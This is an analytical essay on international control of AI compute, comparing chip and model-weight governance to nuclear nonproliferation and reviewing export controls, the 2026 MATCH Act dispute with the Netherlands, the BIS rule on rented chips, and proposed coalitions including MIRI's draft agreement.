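Algorithms are a poor target for control because they are only ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Democracies can't do much to stop skilled people from thinking, talking or changing jobs.

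Electricity is easy to meter, but the meter doesn't show what the power is used for. A site running climate simulations or financial models can look much like one training an AI model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a monitor relying on power use would raise a false alarm. Modest training runs are also hard to spot. BLOOM, an older language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts in training, less than a thousandth of the power of the data centre in Inner Mongolia described earlier.

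Chip-making machines are a better target for control. Only one company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. No other item in the table has so few suppliers. But limiting the machines affects only future chips, not the millions already in data centres. The same machines also make chips for phones.

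Chips have the best combination of ratings among the inputs that developers use directly. Their production is more concentrated than that of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear export controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making an advanced chip depend on one company.

The last column is "no" for every AI input because everything that goes into a dangerous model is also useful for a harmless one. A rule therefore has to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones in some other way. The usual approach is to go by scale, watching only the largest clusters and training runs and leaving small users alone.

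### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares producing an AI model to producing enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, processors turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant makes fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, and both can be monitored.

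The chip's closer counterpart is the centrifuge, and the data centre's is the enrichment plant. Inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium a centrifuge produces, but a chip's output is a file, so to find out what chips have done, inspectors have to gather evidence about the computation itself.

Chips also emit no radiation, which makes them easier to smuggle. Border guards can find nuclear material with detectors, but a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. Radiation also helps inspectors confirm that a material is what its owner says it is. Even after nuclear equipment has gone, inspectors can wipe a cloth across a surface and find particles that the host government has not explained. Chips leave no such evidence once they are removed from a room. They are easiest to detect when many are in use in one place.

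Ordinary commercial use also makes AI chips harder to monitor than uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so a large unexplained stock is suspicious in itself, whereas a large stock of AI chips may only mean that a company has many customers. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their worst category for arms control. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so inspectors would need to see inside them, but AI will be part of so many other systems that no government would permit it.

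Their forecast is about limits on military AI, and a limit on computing power would work differently. If a cap on training applies to everyone, inspectors don't have to decide whether a run is military or civilian. They have to distinguish one very large training run from other work on the same chips, which is a technical problem and probably an easier one, though inspections could still expose secrets.

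START suggests that changing the controlled object can also make the task easier. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Hickey which, drawing on the 1987 missile treaty, concludes that developers could design permitted and restricted AI systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. This would be harder with AI than with missiles, because software, unlike a missile's shape, can change overnight.

### Why copied weights matter so much

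The most serious difference between uranium and chips appears after a model is trained. Much information about how to build a nuclear weapon has spread, but it has rarely been enough, because a builder still needs the uranium. Model weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design, because anyone who steals or downloads them skips the training run, the step that chip controls make difficult.

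Running the model takes far less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations. Training therefore takes as much computing as producing 3 × D tokens, which is 45 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. A group that needed a billion tokens of output, the equivalent of several thousand long books, would use 1/45,000 of the computing that training took.

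The file is small too. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Chip controls still limit how widely someone with a copy of a model can use it. A state would need enormous numbers of chips to run millions of copies at once or to train a successor. The controls do much less to stop a small group that needs only one working copy. Developers also cannot take back a model once they have published it. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone with the weights can cheaply strip out the safety training by training the model a little further. A regime that counted every chip but guarded the weights poorly would lose much of its value with the first theft, so members would have to agree on security for weights as well as limits on hardware.

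### The case against the nuclear model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, rejects the model altogether. It describes nuclear nonproliferation as essentially an export cartel, which works only if the members control something nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Chips meet it for now, but other countries can learn to make them, and knowledge about training models spreads without limit. If freely available models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips won't prevent most of the uses that matter.

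This is a strong argument against trying to stop AI in general from spreading, but it is weaker against limiting the most advanced models, where even a year or two of delay may be worthwhile. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that computing controls mostly affect when others reach a capability, and suggests using the delay to prepare defences.

AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because a state either has them or doesn't. Even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, while AI, like engines or electricity, becomes more valuable by degrees. That is a problem for an AI treaty modeled on the NPT, which divides the world into states with the weapon and states without it. It is much less of a problem for treaties between rivals, since states have capped battleship tonnage and deployed warheads, which also matter by degrees. The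 commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting lead. It calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, but many supporters of a limit fear such a lead.

The last objection is that AI is useful for nearly everything. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so the world can restrict nuclear technology without giving up too much. Klyman and Piliero argue that the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are also clearly separate, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. AI's uses can't be separated this way, since a model that helps chemists find drugs may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

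Klyman and Piliero overstate how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. Some countries reprocess used fuel for their power industries. Klyman and Piliero's example is the American agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. Governments chose that line through negotiation, not because physics required it, which supports Röhrlich's account of where such lines come from. Röhrlich also recalls that several people involved in the early nuclear age thought the bomb's spread could not be stopped, and that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

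The lack of a ready-made line between what is allowed and what is banned does not rule out an agreement on AI. But nuclear negotiators could tie their line to something physical, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium, which is closely related to how near it is to a bomb. The amount of computing in a training run is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A line based on scale would spare most businesses, although the largest training runs are commercial projects too, and their owners would bear the cost.

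Some critics would regulate behaviour instead of objects. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, which did not limit either country's hacking abilities. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest rules on conduct for technologies that are too hard to inspect. Such rules avoid most of the problems of counting and inspection, but a government usually learns of a rival's violation only after the damage is done.

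## Deciding which states must take part

An arms control agreement needs every state whose absence would defeat it, but it doesn't need any others at the start. A state can defeat a limit by doing the forbidden thing itself or by supplying someone else who will. The founders have to ask how soon an outsider could do either. If it would need ten years to become a threat, they have most of that time to bring it in. Inviting it earlier has a drawback, because a new member may want concessions and, in a group that decides by consensus, can block decisions.

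In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues roughly estimate how long other developers would take to catch up if the leading states stopped advancing AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to restrain others, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these estimates, a halt without China would hardly be worth having, while most other countries could join later. These 2025 estimates cover only the time needed to reach the frontier, because nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.

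### Rivals that limited themselves

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began battleship programmes that none of them could easily afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped this race with only five members, those three plus France and Italy. No other country could have spoiled it, because the peace treaty kept Germany from replacing the fleet it had lost, and Russia's navy had decayed since the revolution.

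The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the members also stopped building such ships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew it would accept 60%. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, so Japan's smaller fleet would still be the strongest near home.

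The limits on battleships held for more than a decade. A battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide, and all five governments wanted to save money. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers of the three largest navies, but France and Italy refused its limits. Many Japanese officers had always considered the ratio a humiliation, and their faction gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

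The treaty included the right states but failed because one of them no longer accepted its rank. A fixed ratio between American and Chinese computing power would carry the same risk.

The US-Soviet treaties needed only two members because the superpowers owned more than 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. Under START, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met in confidence and settled disputes by consensus. This arrangement kept other countries' disputes out, but it also let either side halt the commission's work. Russia stopped attending the successor commission under New START after October 2021 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

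Third countries remained an issue in arms control between Washington and Moscow. Moscow argued for years that British and French missiles should count towards the American total, and dropped the demand only shortly before the 1987 missile treaty. When Washington left that treaty in 2019, it blamed Russian violations but also pointed to China, which had built up the kinds of missiles that the two members had given up. In 2020 the United States asked China to join the next round of limits. China refused, saying that its arsenal was a fraction of the size of the other two. The states that need to be in a treaty can change over thirty years, and in AI they might change in two or three.

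### Suppliers that coordinated against buyers

CoCom, the Western committee that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc, began work around 1950 without a treaty. Members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, but each government enforced the lists under its own law, so a buyer could get restricted goods by finding the member that enforced them least carefully.

The Soviet Union obtained restricted equipment from companies in Japan and Norway, both members of CoCom, the group that coordinated Western export controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The machines could cut the curved blades of quieter submarine propellers, but the export papers described simpler machines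 that the rules allowed. An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the case became public only in 1987, after American pressure. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. The extent of the damage is uncertain, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

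CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and also works by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control lists. Few supplier groups can restrict a state that can veto their controls.

The nuclear suppliers had a different problem, which was that France, a major exporter, did not belong to their group. The NPT's rule against exports outside safeguards did not list the equipment it covered. A group of suppliers began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write the list, and the Zangger Committee published it in 1974. In May of that year India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. France had not signed the NPT either.

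Seven suppliers therefore met in London in 1975, outside the NPT framework, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Its controls also had gaps. Pakistan equipped its enrichment programme partly with components from European companies, many of which were not on any control list, and in 2008 the group exempted India from its rules at American urging. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the group during the Cold War, because neither wanted more nuclear states. That makes it a closer precedent than CoCom for an arrangement in which the United States and China keep dangerous AI from everybody else.

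### Who makes an AI chip

Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) design most of the advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they used over 90% of the world's supply of two critical inputs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. CoWoS is a form of advanced packaging that joins the memory and the processor on a single base.

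TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, does about 90% of the most advanced fabrication. It also controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports rounded shares of HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026, with SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18%. SK Hynix held 58% one quarter earlier, so the shares move quickly, but so far only among these three companies.

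The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It relies on German suppliers, among them Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron make many of the other chipmaking tools.

The table shows which states could stop production alone and how soon customers would notice. The delays for fabrication, memory and packaging follow from Epoch AI's estimates that manufacturers make processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. Stockpiles would lengthen these delays.

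| Step | Main companies | State that could block it alone | When chips would run short | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States, for its own companies' designs | Slowly, as existing designs age | Good, led by Huawei |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About four months | Limited, on older machines |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About two months | At smaller scale |
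| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, for about four-fifths of supply | At least two months | Well behind |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, and probably Germany | Years | None in commercial use |

Japan does not appear in the third column, but a group that wanted to deny tools to China would still need it, because Chinese factories could otherwise buy from Tokyo Electron. The United States has more power than its row suggests, because American software, tools and components are used throughout the supply chain, and the country claims authority under its export rules over foreign goods made with them.

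Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude from this concentration that states could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards and, in the worst case, halt production. They assess only whether this is technically feasible. A halt would also require Taiwan and South Korea to close some of their most valuable factories, a large demand to make of states that may not have been invited to the negotiations.

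### How far China can replace each step

China is trying to build every part of this chain at home and has come furthest in design. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* cites figures from the research company IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These are unit counts, and Huawei's chips are generally slower than Nvidia's best.

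Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu also admitted that Huawei can't make enough of them to meet demand even at home. The admission is more informative, because companies are less willing to announce a shortage than a lead over a rival.

The shortage starts in fabrication. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines and makes advanced processors on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, which need several passes to print the finest patterns. About 40% of the chips on each wafer work, against the usual 80%, according to industry estimates in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, thinks Chinese manufacturers cannot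 make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. But by one estimate they own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

Memory is another bottleneck. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT earned 9% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports a forecast that this share could fall as Korean companies begin supplying the next generation of HBM. Chinese buyers seem to have anticipated the problem. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the leading American designers, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US restrictions.

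Denying China foreign chips and tools slows the growth of its computing power but does not cap it. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them, and it has presented a cluster designed to hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A country that put most of the chips it made into one such cluster could still attempt a very large training run.

### Two possible coalitions

The chip supply chain allows two different groups of states. The first is a supplier group of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could deny advanced chips and tools to others, above all China. These states would not need China's consent or have to limit themselves. But they could not see into Chinese data centres or stop the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing chips. They would also have to keep Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, the target of a US rule described in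 ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

An agreement that includes China could limit every country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. China is the only country trying to copy every step of the chip supply chain, so its membership would bring in the one potential alternative supplier. In return, the members would have to accept inspection, and the United States would have to give up its lead. Controlling production would not affect chips already sold, so the team thinks any country with a very large stock of them must also join.

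One advantage of the supplier group is that much of it already exists. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines. The allies disagree about the remaining DUV machines and about servicing the ones China already owns.

### Pressing the Netherlands and Japan

In April 2026 four US senators, two from each party, introduced a bill to settle the disagreement on American terms. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give each ally that makes the equipment 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to adopt countrywide controls on sales to China. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself, directly on the ally's machines or through the components in them. This authority would cover foreign products with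 any American content. Washington could lift the controls once the ally had adopted equivalent ones.

By early December the bill had overcome its main political obstacles. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it, along with two bills on the sale and tracking of AI chips, to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of these measures is law yet. Negotiators softened one clause so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

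The Dutch government has formally rejected the US MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considers such reach over a partner's company unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls and not have them imposed (Digi24, *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*). When European officials complained to the White House, it replied that the idea had come from Congress.

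The resistance is partly about money. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The dispute is also about who decides which sales are allowed. Toshiba Machine had broken rules that Japan had accepted in CoCom when Washington punished it, whereas the MATCH Act would punish companies for sales that their own governments allow. The act may still work because toolmakers can't quickly replace American parts, but it gives them a good reason to start trying. Governments that follow a rule only under threat are also unlikely to put much effort into catching smugglers.

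### Whether denial helps or hurts a deal with China

A supplier group could make a wider agreement easier to reach. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, fewer governments have to take part in verification. The suppliers would already have control lists and sales records, and they could offer chips to China, which might accept limits in exchange. Scher and Thiergart also allow that an agreement might be unnecessary in the short term if chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, because Washington could then regulate frontier AI at home. Huawei's growth since 2024 has made this scenario less likely.

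The harm comes from pushing China to build its own chip supply chain. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies now account for more than 25% of the chipmaking tools sold in the country, up from less than 10% in 2021. Hindustan Times expects the MATCH Act to speed this up. It cites a pseudonymous lithography specialist who thinks that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to a Chinese company that could dismantle them and recruit ASML's local staff. It also notes that sales to China help fund the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. A self-sufficient China would have less need of any bargain, and its chipmaking capacity would be harder to verify. While China depends on TSMC and ASML, other governments can learn much about that capacity from the companies' shipments, but once China has its own supply chain, inspectors would need access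 to Chinese factories.

It is hard to say how much of the push the controls caused. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, well before the American restrictions of 2022. Still, the damage seems hard to reverse. After the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to switch to domestic chips. Washington later permitted the faster H200, but ServerNews reports that shipments to China came to less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Xu's explanation is that Chinese chips may be slower, but nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

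A supplier group that wanted a later agreement with China would have to state credibly what China could do to resume its purchases. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a state buy again once it comes into compliance. The MATCH Act's provision for ending controls depends on allies' conduct, not China's.

### The coalition in the MIRI proposal

Scher and colleagues instead include China from the start. In their draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training above a compute threshold. The two are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, while a technical body coordinates the restrictions and verification. Each can also use its own intelligence services to verify what the other is doing. The council may later admit states with significant power or control over part of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues want as many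 countries as possible to join, but they want changes to require the consent of only a few parties so that the agreement can keep up with the technology.

This avoids the trouble that Russia has caused in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it leaves the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea enforcing limits that they cannot amend. The MIRI team itself counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests how such states might respond. The IAEA offers a more balanced model. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind.

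Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect nearly every state to follow once Washington and Beijing agree, because the two have so much influence. That is plausible for countries that depend on them for trade and chips. The team also says that adherence should ideally be at least as wide as it is for the NPT. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four have nuclear weapons. The team holds that a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, so that level of adherence would be enough only if the holdouts could not get the chips, which makes the supply chain more important to the proposal than the number of signatories.

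The proposal concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough about superintelligence to sign. Even if both were, negotiators would have to work out how to include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Beijing claims the island as its territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Nuclear inspectors have worked around the same difficulty. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in the early 1970s, but the agency kept inspecting its nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

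## Dealing with states that stay outside

Whatever the agreement, some states will refuse to join. Arms control regimes have tried to influence these states by offering members benefits, such as help with nuclear power, and by refusing to trade sensitive goods with non-members. Both methods work only if members control something that outsiders can't easily get elsewhere.

### What the NPT gives its members

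In return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, states that join the NPT get help with civilian nuclear technology as well as permission to use it. Article IV commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge if they can. The IAEA's assistance programmes cover cancer treatment and pest control as well as power stations. Wasil and colleagues point out that the body overseeing the Chemical Weapons Convention supports peaceful chemistry in the same way, and they suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI.

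It is hard to tell how many states these benefits persuaded, but South Korea is one of the clearer cases. In the early 1970s, South Korea was exploring nuclear weapons and also wanted to buy a Canadian power reactor. Canada insisted that it join the NPT first, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. But the United States, which South Korea relied on for military protection, was also pressing it to give up the weapons work, so the reactor alone may not have been enough.

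A benefit gives states no reason to join a treaty if they can get it without joining. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT and lost less than one might expect. All three belong to the IAEA, which does not require its members to join the NPT, so they can still apply for its assistance. For more than twenty years, suppliers could also sell them nuclear equipment. The NPT's export rule required inspections of whatever the supplier sold, but not of the rest of the buyer's nuclear industry, so a non-member could open an imported reactor to inspectors and make bomb material in another one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree to demand inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities until 1992.

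### Trade bans that brought outsiders in

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with non-members according to how dangerous a chemical is. Members may not send non-members any chemical on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents. Since April 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-members in a second group, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. For a third group, which industry uses in bulk, an exporter needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating what the chemical is for.

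The prospect of these bans influenced the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The companies had supported the treaty for years, so trade was only one of their reasons. The bans did not have the same effect on Syria, which stayed out for sixteen years. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. A government with a large civilian industry has a lot to lose from a trade ban, but it may accept the lost trade if it is determined to keep the weapon.

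The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best evidence that trade measures can help make a treaty's membership universal. It could take effect once eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of non-members' refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and its export markets. South Korea, a growing exporter of such products, joined in 1992.

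Money also mattered, since China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of the payments, because both began at almost the same time.

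Two details of the Montreal Protocol matter for AI. Members could exempt a non-member from the trade bans if they found that it was meeting the limits. The protocol's fund also helped countries replace the restricted chemicals with safer ones. AI chips have no such substitute, so an AI agreement would have to reward its members with the chips themselves.

### How buyers got round nuclear denial

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company in the early 1970s and took home designs for uranium centrifuges. After using them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made some of them, and trading companies in Dubai passed them on. The manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, acting on American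 and British intelligence, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying the parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

Khan's network got round the Nuclear Suppliers Group by manufacturing in countries outside it, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which lacked strict export controls. Libya and Iran bought on the black market even though they were members of the NPT. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear weapons. The requirement was sensible, but it does little where a government lacks the staff or the will to enforce it.

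The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule barred India from buying reactors and fuel, but the group exempted India in September 2008 after American lobbying, despite resistance from smaller members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. Supporters argued that India would never give up its weapons, so inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting very few. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. China later sold Pakistan more reactors despite objections from other suppliers.

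The supporters had a point about inspections, but the exemption showed other holdouts that a country with a big enough market can wait for the rules to change. Members of a chip agreement would also be tempted to grant exemptions, because the outsiders that want the most chips are also the most valuable customers.

### Chips as a reward for compliance

The Secure Chips Agreement would avoid one weakness of the NPT by reserving its main benefit, large chip sales, for compliant states. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes building it in four steps. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Next, they would keep a chain of custody that made the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip, and auditors would make random checks.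 The third step would require security features on the chips. Members would wait until the fourth step to cut off states that had not joined.

Belfield expects denial to work partly because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that stockpiled them would soon fall behind. This assumes that the most advanced models keep improving. If the agreement also stopped members from training stronger models, an outsider's old chips would stay useful for longer, and it would face less pressure to join. The proposal also assumes that states will not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. That seems right for states that regulate AI strictly, but a country hoping for investment may want to become one.

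States without a chip industry would want different things depending on how rich they are. The Gulf states can pay for chips, so they would value a dependable right to buy them. Southeast Asian governments want the same for their data centre companies. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders hold back when a borrower can't say when its chips will arrive. A promise that compliant states could import chips without applying for each shipment would remove much of that uncertainty.

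A poor country gains little from the right to buy hardware it can't afford. The equivalent of the Montreal fund would be free or subsidised time on other members' computers, with training for users. Members could also offer early access to models that find security flaws, or help test foreign models before hospitals and ministries adopt them. The agency could withdraw these services from a state that broke the rules. They would also spread chips less than direct sales would, because the hardware would stay where inspectors already monitor it.

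Belfield concedes that the agreement would create a divide like the one many states resent in the NPT, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object. Belfield also judged in 2024 that smuggling under the existing controls was relatively small and insignificant, but later evidence contradicts this.

### Three ways round the American controls

US export controls are the best available evidence of how well denying chips to other states works. But the United States set these rules itself rather than through an international agreement, and the countries the chips pass through had no say in them.

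A Chinese company that can't buy the best American chips can get much of their benefit in other ways, and each of these ways needs a different remedy.

| Route | What reaches the company | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | The chips | Tracking chips after sale, with checks at ports and data centres |
| Renting abroad | Computing power, over the internet | Cloud providers that check who their customers are and who owns them |
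| Copying a model | The weights, or enough of a model's answers to train another | Better security at the developer, and limits on suspicious use |

A tracking system that found every smuggled chip would not stop states outside the agreement from renting chips, because rented chips stay at the locations listed in the seller's records.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but they could apparently rent them in those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service its regulations did not cover.

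On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting such rentals, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

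BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, which the 758th H100 crosses. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of about 750. The National Law Review article puts the number at 223 for Nvidia's newer B300.

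This is a low threshold. The data centre in Inner Mongolia described earlier has more than a hundred times as much capacity. At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s running at full theoretical speed would need over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS adds up capacity across data centres that work together as one, so a provider cannot get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That capacity would be enough to serve many users but awkward to use for training one large model.

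The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume the seller knew about any forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. The National Law Review article notes that the rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them.

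Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and Congress has not passed that bill. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the centre's computing power. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may therefore have been breaking the law for three years. A court could narrow the rule, or a later administration could drop it.

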